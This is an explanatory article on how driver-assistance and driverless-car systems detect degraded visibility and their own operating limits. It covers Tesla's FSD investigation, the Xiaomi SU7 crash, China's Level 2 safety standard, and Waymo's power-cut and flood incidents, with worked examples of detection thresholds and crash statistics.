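A degradation detector is a classifier, software that sorts its inputs into categories. It could take in recent camera images, and perhaps the driving software's confidence in its detections, and produce a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the cameras are to be impaired. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts the driver, slows the car or hands back control.

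Tesla has had at least two such components, which it calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA has asked for each component's threshold, its counts of correct and incorrect results, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. Tesla's figures are not public, so the following ones are invented. Suppose a fleet drives for 10,000 minutes, and glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras in 200 of them.

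| Threshold | Impaired, alarm | Impaired, no alarm (miss) | Clear, alarm (false alarm) | Clear, no alarm | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 9,310 | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 98 | 9,702 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 9,790 | 98.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 almost eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses half of the impaired minutes instead of a tenth. The share of minutes it classifies correctly still rises, because 98% of minutes are clear and even a detector that never raised an alarm would classify those correctly.

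The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 avoids 392 false alarms and adds 30 misses, or about 13 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids only 88 false alarms and adds 50 misses, or fewer than two avoided for each extra miss. An engineer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose 0.5, and one who considers it a hundred times as bad should choose 0.3. But at 0.3, only 27% of alarms are genuine, so drivers may learn to ignore them.

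Engineers can also reduce false alarms, such as those caused by a burst of sunlight between trees, by making the detector wait until the score has stayed high for a second or two. But at 65 mph the car travels another 29 metres during each second of waiting, so a detector that eventually recognises every fog bank may still do so too late.

Adjusting a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a detector that separates clear from impaired images more reliably. More training examples, better cameras or a second kind of sensor could help.

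### The pressure to avoid false alarms

Braking software involves the same trade-off. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating sudden, needless slowdowns, often called phantom braking, in an estimated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers were using FSD, Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system) or Tesla's cruise control. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports a total of about 25,900 complaints to the agency and to Tesla. Investigators found no collisions. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), Tesla reviewed video clips in one internal investigation and judged that 148 showed false-positive slowdowns.

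NHTSA closed its 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles because it saw little danger to drivers and incidents had become rare. It announced the decision on 2 July 2026, the same day as the 24 sets of questions about FSD, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

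No public evidence shows that Tesla fixed phantom braking by making its cars less cautious and thereby caused the crashes in glare and fog. The braking software and the degradation detector are separate components with their own thresholds, and better software can reduce false alarms without increasing missed detections. The timing of complaints also depends partly on publicity, since complaints rose around a recall and media coverage.

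NHTSA has asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility. For each one, it wants the counts of correct and incorrect results and any increase in missed detections. Tesla had until 23 September to answer.

Complaints give a carmaker a reason to raise the threshold. Drivers notice phantom braking at once, and thousands reported it even though it caused no known crash. When the software misses a patch of glare, drivers usually don't notice because nothing is in the road. A company that tunes its software to reduce complaints will therefore hear far more about false alarms than misses, even if the misses are more dangerous.

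Softening the alert is another way to make false alarms less annoying. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons, which are not public, and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who is squinting into the sun or looking away from the screen can hear a chime but may miss a yellow message.

Suppose drivers in the invented fleet notice 95% of alerts with a chime and 60% without one. At a threshold of 0.3, they would notice 171 of the 180 genuine alerts with the chime but only 108 without it. A less sensitive detector, with a threshold of 0.5 and a chime, would do better than the silent 0.3 detector, since drivers would notice about 143 of its 150 genuine alerts. A silent alert may therefore undo much of the benefit of a sensitive detector.

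### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced its degradation detection system as part of that change. It dropped short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Some Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk chief executive Elon Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

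Musk argued that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar added more noise than information. A car that trusts radar echoes from bridges and signs over its cameras will brake when the road is clear. Musk also reasoned that humans drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar, which matters for a company selling cars to the public.

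The evidence on phantom braking gives this argument mixed support. If radar mainly added noise, removing it should have reduced needless braking. But NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the timing of the move to cameras alone, which suggests the change made the problem worse at first. Reports later fell, which suggests Tesla could largely fix the problem in software without bringing radar back.

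The comparison with human drivers is weaker in glare than in other conditions because glare impairs human vision too. On Interstate 17, the sun contributed to one collision before the Tesla arrived and was also in the Tesla driver's eyes. A camera that matches human vision would share this weakness, and the driver supervising the system would be struggling to see at the same moment. Dazzled drivers can lower a visor or slow down, but a system has to recognise the glare before it can respond.

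Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras. In April 2025, it told investors that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, in which differences between very bright areas can be lost. That could plausibly help it detect a car that is barely visible beside a low sun. It could not recover detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum value, and it would help much less in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

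A year later, Tesla executives told investors that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles and tightened its visibility checks. Recent software makes FSD unavailable if residue blocks a camera's view, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash*. This should help with dirt already present when the driver tries to engage FSD, but a sudden burst of glare at 65 mph requires a much faster response. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of FSD, from November 2026, also adjusts the car's speed in bad weather, which would give the cameras and the driver more time.

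### The case for radar or lidar

Glare and fog barely affect radar, so adding radar to a camera helps more in these conditions than adding a second camera. Lidar could also help in glare, though it would help less in fog. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses lidar as well as cameras, according to The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026).

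Ordinary radar might not have saved Johna Story. She was standing on a highway near stopped vehicles, and engineers often design radar-based systems to ignore stationary objects at highway speed, as Ford did with BlueCruise's cruise control. A person also returns a much weaker radar echo than a car. There is a stronger case for lidar or for high-resolution radar, which can better distinguish a stopped car from the bridge above it. Radar would probably have helped more in crashes where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead.

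Even a radar too noisy to control the brakes could help with the alleged defect. If the radar keeps tracking a vehicle that the cameras have stopped detecting, the mismatch is evidence that the cameras are impaired. The system could then warn the driver without braking, so a false radar echo would cause an unnecessary alert rather than a sudden slowdown.

In private messages that Electrek published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but maintained that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that imaging radar is now widespread. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether adding a good radar or lidar prevents more crashes than spending the same money and effort on cameras and software. Crash data could help answer this, but published crash figures do not separate results by sensor and visibility.

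During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency has asked for every related message, test record and technical report. It believes the document is relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of how cameras are limited in the conditions of the nine crashes. Electrek considers it almost certain that the document contains Tesla's own analysis of situations where radar detects what cameras miss. The title fits that reading, but it would also fit a proposal from one engineer or a review of a few incidents. If the document shows that Tesla knew of a serious gap and a practical remedy, the company will find it harder to defend removing radar as a reasonable design choice.

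### "All conditions"

NHTSA has also asked Tesla about 15 public statements by the company and Musk. For each one, Tesla must answer whether it matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests or on the road, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether the company plans to clarify it. Other parts of the request cover the same ground in technical terms:

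| Public statement | Related technical question from NHTSA |
|---|---|
| "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" (Musk) | Which kinds of reduced visibility can the system not recognise? |
| "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" (Tesla) | How far away can it detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare? |
| FSD "gives you back time & energy", with a video of drivers dancing and using coffee makers (Tesla) | Which activities are acceptable, and how do they affect a driver's ability to intervene? |

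Musk made the statement about all conditions in reply to a post whose video described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla can defend these statements as literally true, since a system can operate in fog while a driver watches for its mistakes. The company has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car on its own and that drivers must always be ready to intervene.

A driver reading these statements is likely to take "can operate" to mean "works well". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised a similar concern in 2025, warning Tesla that a feature that appeared to suggest FSD to drowsy drivers could encourage overreliance and imply that FSD was safe without continuous monitoring. The circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

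The statements also affect how to classify the crashes. If FSD's operational design domain includes glare, fog and dust, as "all conditions" suggests, the system performed poorly inside its domain. If the domain excludes them, the system and the driver both failed to notice that the car had left it, and the public statements were wrong. Either way, drivers needed to know which conditions call for extra attention, and they could not learn that from a promise of "all conditions."

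### Why crashes per mile can mislead

Another of the 15 statements is that using FSD makes driving "even safer", and Tesla has published statistics to support claims of this kind. The simplest comparison is between crashes per mile with the system on and off. But drivers can switch the system off in fog, and the system may not engage or may hand back control, so the hardest miles can count as manual driving.

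Suppose drivers cover 90 million easy miles and 10 million hard ones. They use a driver-assistance system for half of the easy miles but only a tenth of the hard ones. In easy conditions, there is one crash per million miles whether the system is on or off. In hard conditions, there are ten per million with the system on and five with it off.

| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
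|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 45 million | 1 million | 45 + 10 = 55 | 1.20 |
| System off | 45 million | 9 million | 45 + 45 = 90 | 1.67 |

The system appears to cut crashes by 28%, although it makes no difference in easy conditions and doubles the crash rate in hard ones. For a fair comparison, an analyst can apply each set of rates to the same mix of driving. If 90% of miles are easy and 10% are hard, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles with the system on and 1.4 with it off, so the crash rate is 36% higher with the system on.

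The raw rate is still useful for some purposes. If drivers reliably switch a weak system off in fog, its weakness there does less harm, and 1.20 correctly describes how often crashes happen while the system is on. But the raw rate does not show what would happen if people used the system everywhere, as a promise of "all conditions" encourages them to do. A stricter visibility check can also lower the crash rate with FSD on without improving its driving, because it leaves more of the miles in hard conditions to the driver.

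Handovers can distort the crash count as well. If FSD disengages one second before an impact, a simple tally would count the crash as the driver's. NHTSA therefore counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before it began. At 65 mph, that covers the last 436 metres. The rule may include some crashes that FSD did not cause, and it misses a crash that happens 20 seconds after a handover in thickening fog. It also doesn't correct for the mix of miles.

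NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving, and for each model. These figures would provide the number of miles for each mode but would not separate sunshine from fog. To correct for selective use, analysts would also need:

- miles by road type, speed, weather and light, with the system on and off
- crashes in the same categories, with the same rules for what counts as a crash
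- the time, place and reason for each disengagement, including those that did not lead to a crash

Tesla's degradation detector cannot be the only source of visibility labels, because any glare, fog or dust it missed would count as clear driving. Analysts can calculate likely sun glare from the time, the car's position and its direction of travel. Fog and dust are harder to reconstruct, but weather station data and recorded video would help.

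Another solution is to compare all the driving of cars with and without the system, including miles when the driver had taken over or never switched it on. Cicchino did this for automatic braking for pedestrians by counting crashes per insured vehicle year. People who pay for FSD may differ from those who don't, so Tesla could offer free trial months to randomly chosen owners and compare their total crashes with those of owners who did not receive the offer.

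Either method would need a great deal of driving to measure the risk in hard conditions. In the example, ten crashes in one million hard miles are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per million miles, and the low end is roughly the rate for drivers without the system.

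## A motorway closure at night: the Xiaomi crash and China's hazard tests

NHTSA has asked Tesla how early its system warns drivers, but the answers are not public. The carmaker Xiaomi published its car's warning times within three days of a fatal crash in China in March 2025.

On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 electric saloon hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway at Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. The driver and two passengers, all students, died. The car was running Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), the Chinese industry's name for Level 2 assistance that follows a route on the motorway, changing lanes and taking slip roads.

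### The last four seconds

Jiemian reported that roadworks had closed part of the motorway and that traffic had to cross to the opposite side. The news site 澎湃新闻 (2025) published the earlier part of Xiaomi's log, and Carscoops gives the steering and braking figures.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switches on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the steering wheel |
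| 22:44:24 | NOA warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver turns the wheel 1° right and presses the brake to 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last reported speed is 97 km/h (60 mph) |

Tongling set up a special investigation team, but police had not published any findings by 7 April 2025, according to 上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025). This reconstruction therefore depends on the log of a company with a stake in the outcome. The log gives times only in whole seconds and leaves the moment of impact uncertain by two seconds, which makes a large difference at this speed.

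Assuming the SU7 slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h between the warning and the impact, it travelled about 59 metres if the gap was two seconds, or 118 metres if it was four. Under hard braking on a dry road, it would have needed about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. If the gap was only two seconds, no driver could have stopped the car in time, however fast they reacted.

The car slowed at only a sixth to a third of the rate of hard braking. The driver may have been trying to steer through the gap, or may not yet have understood what was ahead.

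Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking was not designed to respond to rocks, animals, or the traffic cones and water-filled barriers found at roadworks, according to 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025). The driver was therefore the only backup for these. The standard SU7 also had no lidar, according to ChinaEVHome, though the public log does not show whether lidar would have detected the closure sooner.

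### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers measure takeover time from the alert, or from the start of the hazard, to the driver's first action. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

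According to the log, the SU7's driver took over about one second after the warning, or less than two seconds allowing for rounding. That is faster than the average in these experiments. The table shows what would have happened if the driver had braked as hard as possible after different delays, assuming the car had not already slowed down on its own.

| Time from warning to impact in the real crash | Distance to the barrier | Braking starts at once | Braking starts after 1 second | Braking starts after 2.7 seconds |
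|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 59 m | Hits at 34 km/h | Hits at 89 km/h | Hits at 116 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 89 m | Stops | Hits at 42 km/h | Hits at 114 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 118 m | Stops | Stops | Hits at 83 km/h |

A driver with an average takeover time would have hit the barrier in every case. To stop, that driver would have needed the warning about 152 metres before the barrier, at least 34 metres earlier than it came. A quick driver could have stopped only under the most favourable reading of the log. The late warning therefore explains more of this crash than the driver's reaction time does.

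A safe warning distance also has to allow for drivers who are slower than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use an automated motorway feature in a simulator, either watching the road or reading a newspaper, until the car asked them to resume control in a non-emergency situation. The median driver took about 4.5 seconds while watching the road and 6 seconds while reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. At 116 km/h, a driver who takes 6 seconds would need the warning about 258 metres before an obstacle to stop in time.

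### Why watching the road is not enough

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a car that almost never makes a mistake is a similar task. The SU7's driver had been using NOA for 17 minutes when the obstacle warning came, and the previous alert in the published log was more than seven minutes earlier.

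Drivers can crash even when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for about 30 minutes. A car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the system did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They did not realise in time that they would have to act, because they expected the car to respond.

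Experience with a system's mistakes can change that expectation. 上观新闻 describes Kang Lin, a professional tester who was travelling at 90 km/h on an elevated road when he saw a damaged "slow down" sign. Most of the lettering had fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. Kang guessed that the car would mistake the sign for a red traffic light and put his foot over the accelerator. When the car braked hard, he overrode it almost at once and avoided a possible rear-end collision. Ordinary owners have seen far fewer of these errors, so they have less idea when to expect one.

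After the Tongling crash, motorway signs in several provinces began to warn drivers about using driver assistance. One message warned of roadworks ahead and told drivers to switch the system off, according to 中国新闻周刊 (2025). Lin Zhigui, an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, told the magazine that digital maps already mark roadworks and that carmakers' systems will use this information in future. A map could alert a car kilometres before its sensors can detect the cones, but only if someone updates the map when the road crew arrives.

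### Dongchedi's hazard tests

In July 2025, the car site Dongchedi, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, tested Level 2 systems in dangerous situations on Chinese roads. It ran the tests with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). On a closed motorway, 36 cars each faced six scenarios, for a total of 216 runs. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reported "216 crashes" in its headline, but some of the runs ended safely. The urban test put 26 cars through nine scenarios each, for a total of 234 runs, according to Supercar Blondie's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*.

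The motorway hazards included a sudden cut-in, an aggressive merge, a dummy wild boar running across the road, and an unlit construction zone with a stationary truck. In town, the cars met a roundabout, a reversing car, a scooter, and a child running into the road.

The average pass rate was 35.74%, according to iChongqing. In the night-time roadworks scenario, 47% of the cars avoided danger (consistent with 17 of 36). When a child ran out, 58% stopped safely (consistent with 15 of 26). Fifteen models passed none of the motorway scenarios.

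The Tesla Model 3 and Model X did best on the motorway, each passing five of six scenarios. InsideEVs reports that the Model X failed in the construction zone and the Model 3 failed to avoid the boar. Other leading cars, such as the Xpeng G6 and the BYD Z9GT, passed three. In town, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios, but the Model 3 passed only five.

Engineers have good reasons to question the ranking. Each car had only one attempt at each scenario, so a car that avoids the truck half the time had an even chance of passing. The hazards may also have differed between runs. If a car is closing on another at 50 km/h, and the other cuts in half a second later than planned, the first car has 7 metres less room. A stationary truck is easier to reproduce than a cut-in, although the approach speed and headlight setting can still vary.

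Luck cannot explain all the results, however. If the 36 cars had been equally good, with a 36% chance of passing each run, only two or three would have failed all six motorway scenarios. In fact 15 did, so some systems really were much worse than others. Chance could more easily explain the gap between a car with five passes and one with three. Tesla's results are harder to attribute to chance, because its two cars together passed 10 of 12 runs, which would happen only about once in 900 times at the average rate. But Tesla was singled out from more than 20 brands after the results were known, so those odds overstate the evidence.

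The most reliable finding is that many cars can fail. One collision with a truck in a dark work zone proves that a system can hit it, even if a second run would have gone well, whereas one pass proves little. At least 19 of the 36 cars failed a hazard that drivers could plausibly meet on any motorway at night. The tests are weaker evidence about sensors. Tesla's camera-only system beat some cars with lidar, but those cars also had different software, so the comparison cannot isolate lidar's effect.

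Dongchedi described the tests as public education, and they suit that purpose better than choosing between two good cars.

### Limits on advertising and software updates

Chinese regulators had begun to tighten the rules before the crash. On 25 February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and remote software updates for cars with driver assistance, as the law firm CMS explains in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

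On 16 April, less than three weeks after the crash, the ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also barred them from using remote updates to test and improve these systems on customers' cars without approval, Reuters reported. Advertising can give drivers the expectation that led people to crash in Victor and colleagues' experiment, and an update can change a car's behaviour after its owner has learned when to be careful.

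In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (Li, 2025) reports that the draft insists on continuous driver involvement in order to curb marketing terms such as "zero takeover". Carmakers and suppliers including Xiaomi, Tesla, BYD and a Huawei affiliate helped write the standard, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). These companies know where their systems fail, but they also have an interest in tests their cars can pass.

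### The roadworks test in the draft standard

The consultation draft of *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (工业和信息化部, 2025) includes a test that resembles the Tongling closure. In a preliminary run, the car passes a roadworks sign and a sign for fewer lanes at its highest permitted set speed, and the testers record its speed 150 metres after the second sign. In the main run, the car drives at that speed towards a row of cones across the road. If the system can operate at night, the testers repeat the run in the dark, with background light of no more than 1 lux.

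To pass, the system must stay on and avoid a collision. A car that detected the cones late, handed control to the driver and then hit them would fail. Requiring the system to handle the closure itself is more demanding than requiring a better warning. The draft applies this test to every navigation system that works on motorways.

The draft does not apply the cone test to basic systems that only keep a lane or change lanes when the driver asks. About 70% of new passenger cars in China had combined steering and speed assistance in 2026, and just over 30% had navigation assistance, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The draft would therefore exempt the systems in nearly 40% of new cars.

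The draft also requires only one run of each test, the same number Dongchedi did. A system that hits the cones one time in five would have a 64% chance of passing both the day and night runs, if the runs are independent. Repeating the test would catch more of these systems.

Other night tests involve an overturned car, a car cutting in and a brown cardboard box 50 cm high. The road is dry throughout, with good grip and clear lane markings, so darkness is the only adverse condition.

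### Testing whether a car notices rain and fog

Separate tests check whether the car detects that it has left its operational design domain. The manufacturer declares how much rain and fog the domain includes. Testers then drive the car by day through at least 200 metres of rain or fog beyond those limits and record whether it alerts the driver to take control before it reaches the end of that stretch.

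| Worst weather in the declared domain | Weather in the test |
|---|---|
| No rain | 10 mm an hour |
| Rain of up to 14.9 mm an hour | 20 mm an hour |
| Rain of up to 29.9 mm an hour | 40 mm an hour |
| Rain of up to 49.9 mm an hour | 70 mm an hour |
| No fog | Visibility of 350 m |
| Fog with visibility down to 200 m | Visibility of 150 m |
| Fog with visibility down to 100 m | Visibility of 75 m |
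| Fog with visibility down to 50 m | Visibility of 25 m |

These tests measure something most ratings don't cover. They also make it harder for carmakers to declare a narrow domain and leave the driver to notice when the car has left it.

The draft's weakness is that its track tests are easier for manufacturers that claim their systems can handle the worst weather. A manufacturer that declares the heaviest class of rain or the thickest class of fog skips the corresponding boundary test, because there is no worse class to drive into. The other motorway track tests take place in dry weather, so they would not show whether the system can drive in a downpour. The manufacturer must still verify its declared conditions and submit documents, and there are road tests as well. None of the boundary tests combines fog or rain with darkness.

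### Monitoring the driver

Above 10 km/h, a navigation system must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. These are the latest times at which the draft allows each response, counted from the moment the driver's hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road:

| Driver's behaviour | First alert | Stronger alert | Order to take control | Car begins to stop itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
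| Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road | 10 s | 20 s | None required | 30 s |
| Hands off, eyes not confirmed | 5 s | 15 s | None required | 25 s |
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 23 s |

The final standard keeps the 10-second limit and blocks the system for half an hour after three violations, according to *智驾新国标明年落地* (陈, 2026). *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (太原新闻网, 2026) explains that drivers must also complete training before they use the system, and must hold the wheel and keep watching the road.

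These rules should reduce long periods of inattention, such as a driver falling asleep or watching a film. They would probably have made less difference at Tongling. The rules allow a driver to look away for five seconds before the first alert. At 116 km/h the car covers 161 metres in that time, which is farther than the SU7 travelled between its warning and the barrier. The published log also lists only two attention alerts in 17 minutes, too few for a three-strike rule to block the system. And a driver who obeyed every alert could still look straight at an obstacle and hit it, as the 21 people did.

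### Handover duties in China and under UN Regulation 171

Like UN Regulation 171, the Chinese draft requires the system to detect the domain's boundaries and end assistance in a controllable way, but it specifies the warning in more detail. The system must alert the driver shortly before it crosses a boundary it has detected. After crossing, it must use light, sound and a physical signal such as vibration to signal that the driver must take control, and continue until the driver is steering again or the car begins to stop itself.

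The ministry says that its final standard matches the UN regulation on core technical content but has more detailed requirements for the domain, driver monitoring and user information, according to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard also adds track scenarios with set procedures and pass conditions.

After the Tongling crash, 南方都市报 asked whether any standard set a minimum time for a driver to take over. The draft's clause on controllability requires designers to allow for the driver's reaction time when the car is about to leave its domain, but doesn't specify how many seconds. That is consistent with Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be ready at every moment. However, each manufacturer then has to choose which driver to design for, and a warning timed for the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' review would come too late for many others.

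Chinese authorities approved the final standard, GB 47955—2026, on 27 June 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but not for every new car at once. In the version the ministry completed in April, models seeking new approval had 13 months to comply after the standard takes effect, and models already approved had 25, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. Those deadlines would fall in February 2028 and February 2029. In November 2026, Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* said the standard would stop carmakers from competing to advertise "L2.5" and "L2.9" systems without having to verify the claims.

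## Driverless taxis that must recognise their own limits

The driver at Tongling had at most four seconds between the warning and the barrier. A Level 4 taxi has no driver to warn, so the car itself must detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo has more experience of this than most companies. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

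### How a Level 4 service keeps to its domain

Waymo owns its whole fleet and can change its limits within a day, whereas a company that sells cars has little control over where people drive them. Waymo enforces much of this before a car meets any difficulty. The cars work in set areas and follow Waymo's own maps, which the company can edit to keep them off a road. Weather rules restrict driving at times and places where the risk is high, and Waymo can suspend service in an entire city during a severe storm.

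These measures can't cover every situation, so a car on the road can also contact a human agent. Waymo calls this remote assistance. The agent answers questions about an unusual scene, such as whether it is safe to proceed, and the software continues driving. This works only if an agent responds quickly and the car can wait safely.

If the trip cannot continue, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, and how safe that is depends on where it stops. Parking at the kerb is usually best, but a car that has lost a sensor may only be able to stop in its lane, where other traffic has to avoid it. That is mostly a nuisance on a quiet 25 mph street, but on a fast, unlit road the car becomes a stationary obstacle like the ones the two Fords using BlueCruise hit at over 70 mph.

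### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic signals on major roads. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A single dark signal was therefore well within their operational design domain.

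At some of these junctions, however, the car first requested confirmation from a remote agent. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer on streets that were already jammed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

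A backlog can grow quickly when taxis send requests faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 800 taxis each reach a dark signal every two minutes and request confirmation at one signal in ten. They send 40 requests a minute, but ten agents who need 30 seconds for each request can answer only 20 a minute. The queue grows more slowly over time because waiting cars send no new requests. It levels off when 400 cars are moving and 400 are waiting, with each car waiting about 20 minutes for an answer.

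| Share of dark signals where a car requests confirmation | Requests a minute at the start | Requests the agents can answer | Cars waiting once the queue levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 20 | About 400 |
| 1 in 15 | 27 | 20 | About 200 |
| 1 in 25 | 16 | 20 | Few |

A modest change in how often the cars request help can therefore determine whether half the fleet or almost none of it stands still. Delays are worse on real streets than in this example, because a waiting taxi also blocks the traffic behind it, including other taxis.

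As the power cut went on and officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service. It had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would refine the confirmation checks, revise its emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

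The software change addresses the cause of the backlog, but fewer checks give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that day. A car that applies the four-way-stop rule without requesting a check while an officer is waving other traffic through could be more dangerous than one that waits. Waymo's cars therefore need to distinguish junctions where the signals are simply out from those where an officer has taken charge, and to keep requesting help when an officer is directing traffic.

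### When one event affects every car

Average figures don't show whether many taxis get stuck at once, even when every car is reliable. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 taxis, and each taxi is stuck 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year. In the first fleet, the taxis get stuck independently. On average, one is blocking a street at any given moment, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is roughly one in nine million. In the second, a shared cause stops all 1,000 taxis together for just under nine hours, once a year. Only the second fleet could bring a city's traffic to a halt, but the average hours lost per taxi would be the same for both.

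Human drivers have shared weaknesses too, and the power cut also caused gridlock among them, but they don't all run the same software or wait for the same small group of agents. An ODD written for a single car, with an entry such as "dark signals: yes", leaves out how many cars support staff can help at once. For a driverless fleet, that number is as real a limit as the heaviest rain its sensors can handle.

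### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was swept into a creek in San Antonio.

In the Tesla investigation, the alleged defect is that the car doesn't detect when its cameras are impaired. In this recall, the taxi detected the hazard but responded badly. The recall report leaves the entry for the cause blank, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the software had no rule that made the taxi stop for water in its path. Such a rule is hard to write because most water on a road is shallow, and a taxi that stopped at every puddle would block fast roads whenever it rained. The right threshold for stopping depends on how the two errors compare in harm.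 If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the taxi should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 0.5%.

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It then recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software while it worked on a permanent remedy.

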